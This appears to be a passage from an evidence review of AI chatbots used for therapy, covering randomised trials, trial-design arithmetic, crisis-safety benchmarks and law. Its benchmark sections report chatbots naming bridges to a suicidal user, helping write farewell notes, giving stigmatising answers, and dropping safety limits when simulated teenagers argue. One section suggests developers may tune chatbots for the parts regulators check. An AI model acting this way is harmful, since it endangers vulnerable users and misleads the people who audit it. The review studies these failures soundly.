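Kai's users improved by less than one point on anxiety, and more than half of their advantage over the other students came from those students getting worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, a period that included Israel's war with Iran in June, so stress may have been rising for everyone. Preventing a rise in anxiety is a real benefit, but it is different from relieving an anxiety disorder, and most of these students' scores didn't suggest they had one.

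Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it wasn't clear whether students felt less anxious or depressed. A small average change can hide large changes in a minority, and there is some sign of that here. Among students who began with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 57% of those using Kai finished below 10, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list. The last two figures are surprisingly low, because people with high scores tend to move back towards the average. More than half of the waiting-list students with high scores for post-traumatic stress did so over the same 12 weeks.

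The anxiety result also can't show that Kai matches effective therapy, because students who attended the group therapy ended up no less anxious than those who waited.

A group of 20 is a poor stand-in for individual therapy. Even if the psychologist said nothing and the students split the time equally, each would get four and a half minutes a session, or 54 minutes over the whole course. Students attended the groups for about 15 hours on average. Kai's users spent a similar amount of time with the chatbot, averaging 82 minutes a week or about 16 hours over 12 weeks, but all of it was about their own problems. Kai was also available whenever a student felt anxious. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that these differences, rather than the content of the therapy, may account for the results.

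The depression result is better evidence for Kai than its small size suggests. Group therapy reduced depression by 1.25 points more than the waiting list. In the second report, Kai's advantage over group therapy was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.30. The whole interval favors Kai, so the data are hard to reconcile with Kai being worse. Three months later, the interval ran from 1.90 points better to 0.18 points worse, although a third of the students had dropped out by then. For mildly distressed students, Kai was probably at least as good at reducing depression as group therapy, which itself helped.

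The trial has several limitations. The students knew which treatment they were getting, and all the outcomes came from questionnaires they filled out themselves. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. However, an assistant with no tie to the company handled the random assignment. The team registered the trial on May 12, 2025, a month after data collection began. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that the software flagged as high-risk.

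### The closest comparisons with individual help

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to either an autonomous chatbot or a full course of individual therapy with an experienced therapist. The closest is a Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), which enrolled 263 adults with social anxiety. Most worked through nine online modules over nine weeks and received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

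An LLM wrote the feedback for half of the participants who received it. A psychologist checked each message before sending it but never changed one. Ten psychology students in their final term of clinical training and three licensed psychologists wrote the feedback for the other half. The investigators told some participants the truth about who wrote their feedback and misled the others, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing it came from a person. Another group got the modules without feedback, and a final group went on a waiting list.

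Social anxiety fell substantially with both kinds of feedback. On a scale from 0 to 68, participants with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback, after adjustment. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided in advance to call AI feedback non-inferior if it was worse by no more than 3.32 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. The 95% interval ran from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse, so they could not rule out a larger deficit. They had planned to recruit 480 people, but the trial stopped early. Their Bayesian analysis gives a 79% chance that the difference is within 3.32 points in either direction, a 17% chance that AI feedback is worse by more than that, and a 4% chance that it is better by more than that.

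Even a clear pass would have been hard to interpret, because feedback from either a human or an AI may not have helped. People who got feedback ended with an average score of 26.2, and people who got only the self-help modules ended with 24.4. If human feedback has no effect, equally ineffective AI feedback would match it. Researchers call this a lack of assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial could not reliably distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. The comparison with the modules-only group was itself weak, because only 20 of its 44 members filled in the final questionnaire.

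The trial suggests that distrust of AI may matter less than people expect. Beforehand, 74% of applicants rated treatment with human feedback as more credible than with AI feedback. But whether participants believed their feedback came from a human or an AI had no detectable effect on their symptoms or their rating of the alliance. Their beliefs were not very strong, however. At the end, participants told to expect human feedback gave an average rating of 46.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

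In a small Chinese trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned 90 anxious young adults to no treatment or to four weeks of CBT in live conversations with either a chatbot or a human peer counsellor. The counsellors were psychology and psychiatry undergraduates with three months' training. Participants in both treatment groups thought they were talking to an AI, which removes much of the effect of expectations. Anxiety fell significantly in both groups, but in the main analysis neither did significantly better than no treatment, so the fall is not good evidence that either treatment worked.

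Participants thought they had benefited less from the chatbot than from the counsellors, whom they described as more flexible and supportive. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the trial took place in 2024, and the counsellors were undergraduates with three months' training. The result is therefore weak evidence about how current models compare with expert therapists.

These trials also provide evidence on whether an alliance with a program helps people recover. Kai's users who reported a stronger alliance improved more, but they may have reported it because they were already improving. Hlynsson and colleagues tracked which came first and found that a stronger alliance predicted slightly lower anxiety a few weeks later, while lower anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance. This result came from an exploratory analysis of 86 people, so it needs repeating.

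### What pooling the trials adds

A meta-analysis can reduce the error from small samples, but it can't make comparisons that the trials didn't. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials in university students, grouped by comparator. Compared with waiting lists and similar controls, chatbots had an effect size of 0.41 for depression (three comparisons) and 0.44 for anxiety (four). If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, an effect size of 0.41 is about two points. This estimate is lower than the 0.6 to 0.7 from the earlier pooled analysis of 15 trials, perhaps partly because it covers only students, many of whom have mild symptoms.

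Shao and colleagues found no reliable benefit from chatbots over active controls. Both trials with such controls compared MYLO, a chatbot that follows fixed rules to help people think through a problem, with a version of the 1966 program ELIZA. The estimates slightly favoured ELIZA, though the intervals were very wide, from 0.6 standard deviations in MYLO's favour to 0.9 against it. Neither program resembles a current LLM, so the result doesn't show how well one would do. It is still a good reason to require that a modern chatbot beat a simple conversational program before anyone credits its therapeutic techniques.

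Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the first set of results as low and of the second as very low. They did not pool any comparison with human therapy, and they found only one trial in students that made such a comparison, the Kai trial.

### A trial that would decide the matter

Researchers could directly test whether AI matches human therapists by running a non-inferiority trial that randomly assigns patients with diagnosed depression to an AI or to individual CBT with therapists who work as they normally do.

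The investigators would first have to choose a margin well below the benefit of therapy itself, or a useless chatbot could pass. If therapy beats no treatment by 0.6 standard deviations, a margin of 0.6 would put an AI with no effect right on the boundary. With a margin of 0.2, about one point on the PHQ-9, an AI that passed would provide at least two-thirds of therapy's benefit.

The margin largely determines the size of the trial. If the AI and the therapists are equally good, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ margin² patients. The 1.96 limits an AI that is worse by exactly the margin to a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 1.28 gives an AI that is truly equal a 90% chance. For a margin of 0.2, that is 2 × 10.5 ÷ 0.04, or about 525 patients per group. The last column of the table allows for a third of patients dropping out.

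| Margin in standard deviations | Margin in PHQ-9 points | Patients per group with final data | Patients per group to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | about 2,100 | about 3,150 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | about 525 | about 790 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | about 235 | about 350 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | about 85 | about 125 |

These numbers change substantially if the AI is even slightly better or worse than human therapists. If the AI were truly worse by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference no patient would notice, a trial would need about 935 patients per group to have the same chance of passing at a margin of 0.2. If it were truly better by 0.1, the trial would need only about 235 per group.

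Differences between therapists also increase the number of patients a trial needs. Patients who share a therapist tend to have similar results, so ten patients of one therapist provide less information than ten who each have a different therapist. If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes and each treats ten patients, the trial needs about 645 patients per group instead of 525, and about 65 therapists.

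Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. Hurried therapists, patients too well to improve much and people who never open the app all make the two groups' results look more alike. A third group, given no treatment or only a workbook, would show whether the therapists helped and by how much. Patients in that group could start treatment after three months, so that nobody went without it for the full follow-up.

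Patients will know whether they are talking to a therapist in person. But interviewers who don't know who received which treatment can assess patients' depression, in addition to the usual questionnaires. To learn whether improvements last, the interviewers would have to see patients again after 6 to 12 months, as Kabrel calls for. They should also try to reach people who dropped out, since dropouts may have fared worse and one group may have more of them.

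Unlike a drug, AI software can change during a trial. Hlynsson and colleagues began with one OpenAI model and switched to GPT-5.1 after the first weeks. Kuta and colleagues' participants started on GPT-4o, and the app moved them to a smaller model when they reached their message limit. The simplest solution is to keep the model, its instructions and its safety rules fixed for the whole trial, which makes the result clear but soon out of date. Alternatively, investigators could add new versions as they come out and record which one each patient used, but each version might then have too few patients to be judged separately.

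Recruitment could be the hardest part. The Wysa trial enrolled 76 (3.5%) of the 2,161 patients it screened. At that rate, a trial with two groups of 790 patients would have to screen about 45,000. The Kai team enrolled 977 of the 1,032 volunteers it screened, but these were students who mostly had mild symptoms. Mildly distressed volunteers are much easier to find than the patients therapists usually treat.

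The Kai team may provide a closer comparison. Its ISRCTN trial registry entry describes a second experiment with three groups: Kai, face-to-face therapy at the university's counselling service, and a waiting list. Comparing the counselling and waiting-list groups would show whether the counselling worked. Suppose each group had about 325 students, as in the first experiment, and none dropped out. If Kai were as effective as counselling, the experiment would have a 90% chance of showing that Kai was worse by less than a margin of about 0.25 standard deviations, or 1.2 points on the GAD-7. If a third of the students dropped out, the margin would have to be about 0.31 standard deviations.

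## Crises, rare harms and long treatment

A trial with 790 patients in each group could show that AI matches therapists on average and still miss a difference in rare but serious harms. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and ten worsen by 20 points on the PHQ-9 because it handled a crisis badly. Those ten raise the group's average score by only 0.02 points. Handling crises is part of a therapist's job, so equal averages don't show that AI can do the whole job. Most of the evidence on crises comes from simulated clients.

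### Stigma and unsafe replies in 2025

The best-known warning, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), came from a team led by Stanford researchers. The team gave GPT-4o and four Llama models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, then asked questions from a US national survey, such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about people with mental health conditions 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75% of the time. No model gave stigmatising answers about people with everyday troubles.

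These answers may be weak evidence of how a model would treat a client. Members of the public who answered the same survey in 2018 showed about as much stigma towards alcohol dependence as GPT-4o did, and no therapists took this test.

For the second test, which is closer to therapy, Moore and colleagues wrote ten messages, two for each of five problems: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. In one, a client who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested seeing a professional and then named some bridges. All the models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, although their instructions summarised clinical guidelines. On delusions, GPT-4o did so about 45% of the time. Five commercial therapy chatbots averaged about 50%, while 16 human therapists averaged 93%.

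The therapists' lead is large, but the comparison was rough. Each therapist saw only half the messages, so the 93% comes from about 80 replies, all graded by one researcher. Some of the grading criteria are also debatable. When a client claimed to be dead, a reply passed only if it said they were probably alive. Every LLM instead asked the client to say more, which some clinicians might accept as a first step.

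Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues at Brown University (2025) studied longer conversations in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors held 110 self-counselling sessions with LLMs. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions that the researchers had simulated from public transcripts. The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, including mishandling suicidal feelings and giving a false impression of empathy. In several sessions, the LLM classified quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". The study was designed to identify kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show how often LLMs make them or whether human counsellors make fewer. The models tested are also old, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

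### What newer models still get wrong

Newer models do much better in obvious crises. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in September 2026, tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 simulated clients. Of these clients, 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes from several at once. On a combined score for judging and exploring these risks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 96 out of 100 and the worst got 52.

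The models differed mainly in how well they asked about risk. Their scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8, but their scores for exploring the risk ranged from 22 to 93. A low-scoring model might comfort a client who is afraid of her partner without asking whether she is safe tonight.

No human therapists took the K-Bench test, so a score of 96 doesn't show that a model matches them. Vowels and colleagues checked that the simulated clients wrote like real people, but only against conversations with people who were not at risk.

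In August, the nonprofit Transluce published a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been clear. Some told the user to seek support but provided what the user had asked for in the same reply, much as GPT-4o had done with the bridges.

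Results with simulated teenagers are more worrying. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had about nine versions, in which the teenager might speak openly, hide something, decline help or argue. The models failed 43.3% of the safety checks, or 24.9% when they were told that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. They missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and the extra instructions didn't reduce that figure.

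These failure rates look far worse than the K-Bench scores partly because Mock and colleagues counted a check as failed if the model failed it in any version of the scenario. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing each version would fail at least one of nine 61% of the time. In individual conversations, the models failed about 20% of the checks when the teenager accepted help and 24% when the teenager declined it. Counting the worst version makes sense for safety, since a real teenager may behave like the one in any version, but the result isn't comparable with an average.

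The most blatant failures of 2025 have therefore become much rarer, but models still often miss danger that a client only hints at. It is less clear whether stigma has declined, because neither K-Bench nor SAFE-Teen repeated the survey questions.

### When the client refuses help

People in a crisis often turn down the first offer of help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to such refusals. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject.

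Every chatbot began by recommending outside help, doing so in 99.7% of first replies. But Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so giving up sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but rarely asked about safety once the subject had changed. Suicide prevention courses teach people to find out why someone doesn't want help, but almost none of the chatbots tried this. They asked about it in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help.

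Pressure also weakened chatbots' limits. When simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen argued with a refusal, the models became 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis, give advice on medication or help with substance misuse. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the models produced before replying. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but left out a necessary step, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it included every step. Models that deliberately left out a step usually did so because the teenager had already refused help. The models often failed at deciding what to do, which a test of knowledge wouldn't reveal.

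### How many users it takes to rule out a rare harm

Simulations show what a chatbot might write, but not how many people come to harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) covered 119 papers. The 32 papers that discussed harms in general without new data described 22 kinds, including false information, emotional dependence and the sudden loss of support when a service shuts down. The rates of most of these harms are unknown. Of the 29 empirical papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to written cases. The review found no research on whether bad replies worsen users' mental health.

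Cause and effect are also hard to separate in studies of real users. A review by Diel and colleagues describes a survey that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial of 981 people, those who chose to use a chatbot more did worse, but the amount of use researchers assigned had no significant effect. Heavy use may therefore be a sign of distress more than a cause of it. The review left out benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

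Small trials can't rule out rare harms either, even if nobody in them is harmed. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no harm is about 3 ÷ n. The Therabot trial gave the chatbot to 106 people. If none of them had suffered a particular serious harm, a rate of 2.8% would still have been possible. That limit would apply only to supervised use, and not to people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, whom the trial excluded.

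To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 users, researchers would need to follow 30,000 users and find no cases. If they found one case, they would need about 47,000.

They would also need a comparison group, because depressed people have crises whether or not they use a chatbot. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 clients has a serious crisis while seeing a therapist and 2 in 1,000 do while using a chatbot. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly 30 times as many as the trial of average symptoms.

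Popular chatbots have so many users that such small rates matter. Diel and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. If a chatbot's replies seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of them, that would be about 100 people.

An individual human therapist couldn't meet this standard of proof. A therapist who takes on 60 new clients a year for 30 years treats 1,800 people, so even a career without any serious harm would only rule out rates above 1 in 600. Nobody has a good count of serious harms across the profession either, partly because sessions are private and a client who gets worse might have done so without therapy. In Moore and colleagues' test, 7% of the therapists' replies were inappropriate. Vowels and colleagues cite research in which clinicians predicted suicide attempts better than chance but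 missed many of them, and most of the patients they considered at risk did not attempt suicide.

Therapists have never provided proof of safety, so it would be unfair to demand it from chatbots. But a flaw in a chatbot can affect all its users at once, while a poor therapist harms only their own clients. If someone notices the flaw, the developer can also correct it for everyone.

### Severe illness and months of treatment

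The Therabot and Kai trials excluded the clients for whom mistakes are most dangerous. Treatment in these and similar trials of therapy chatbots lasted only 3 to 12 weeks.

Simulations can include sicker clients, but their results differ. In K-Bench, the average overall score barely fell, from 96.8 for clients at low risk to 96.4 for those in imminent danger. RicardoRei (2025), head of AI research at the company Sword Health, reported that twelve models, including GPT-5, averaged below 4 on the 1-to-6 scale of MindEval, a benchmark he helped build. The models did worse when symptoms were severe, and worse in conversations of 40 turns than in those of 20. K-Bench included newer models and used different criteria, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to progress in the models.

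K-Bench also stopped every conversation after 20 turns, sometimes before the model could make a safety plan or a referral. Vowels and colleagues didn't deduct points for steps the conversation never reached. The high scores therefore mostly measure how models handle the opening of a crisis conversation.

Advice on severe conditions is also harder to mark. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 written cases, including first-episode schizophrenia, anorexia and borderline personality disorder. It used no answer key because experts often disagree about the right treatment. When asked about a particular type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often suggested options they had rated as unsuitable, though usually with conditions. Each case centred on one main condition, whereas a real client may have anorexia, drink heavily and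 be afraid to go home.

Some dangers appear only over time. A client's PHQ-9 score might rise from 12 to 17 over two months while she says every week that things are fine. A good therapist would notice the rise, ask about it and change the treatment. A therapist who meets her in person might also see that she has lost weight, which a text chatbot can't see. None of the crisis simulations follows a client for two months.

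A client who reveals more may not get more help. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports an experiment in which this happened with OLMo, an open model. The experiment covered only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders in which a user could mention seven risk factors, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Using real conversations can make such tests more realistic, as in DelusionEval (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond partway through real transcripts.

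### Acting outside the conversation

Therapists sometimes have to do more than talk. Moore and colleagues reviewed ten guidelines and treatment manuals and found that therapists may need to arrange a hospital stay, help with housing or work, or keep a suicidal client away from dangerous objects. Vowels and colleagues point out that a general chatbot usually can't confirm who or where a user is, contact the right service or check that help arrived.

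Developers could give an AI agent some of these powers, but most of its alarms could be false, as in the earlier example of the family doctor's clinic. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million users, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Sending the police or an ambulance each time would frighten thousands of people and might lead others to hide their suicidal thoughts.

### What the law allows

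In 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing mental health services, as Sentio mentions in discussing its experiment. The ban can delay the use of AI therapists there however good they are, so we can't predict when AI will replace therapists just from when it will match them. The absence of a ban also doesn't show that a system is competent. Iftikhar and colleagues found that a "Therapist" character on the site Character.AI, which claimed to be a licensed counsellor, had taken part in more than 40 million conversations.

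Laws can also change how chatbots behave in tests. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. All 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study made such a referral, but their behaviour varied widely after a refusal, which the rule doesn't cover. Developers may have trained the chatbots for the part that regulators check.

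A ban can also keep researchers from collecting the evidence that would justify lifting it. If a state allows AI therapy only when a licensed therapist approves every message, a trial there can measure how well the therapist and the AI work together, but not how well the AI would do alone.
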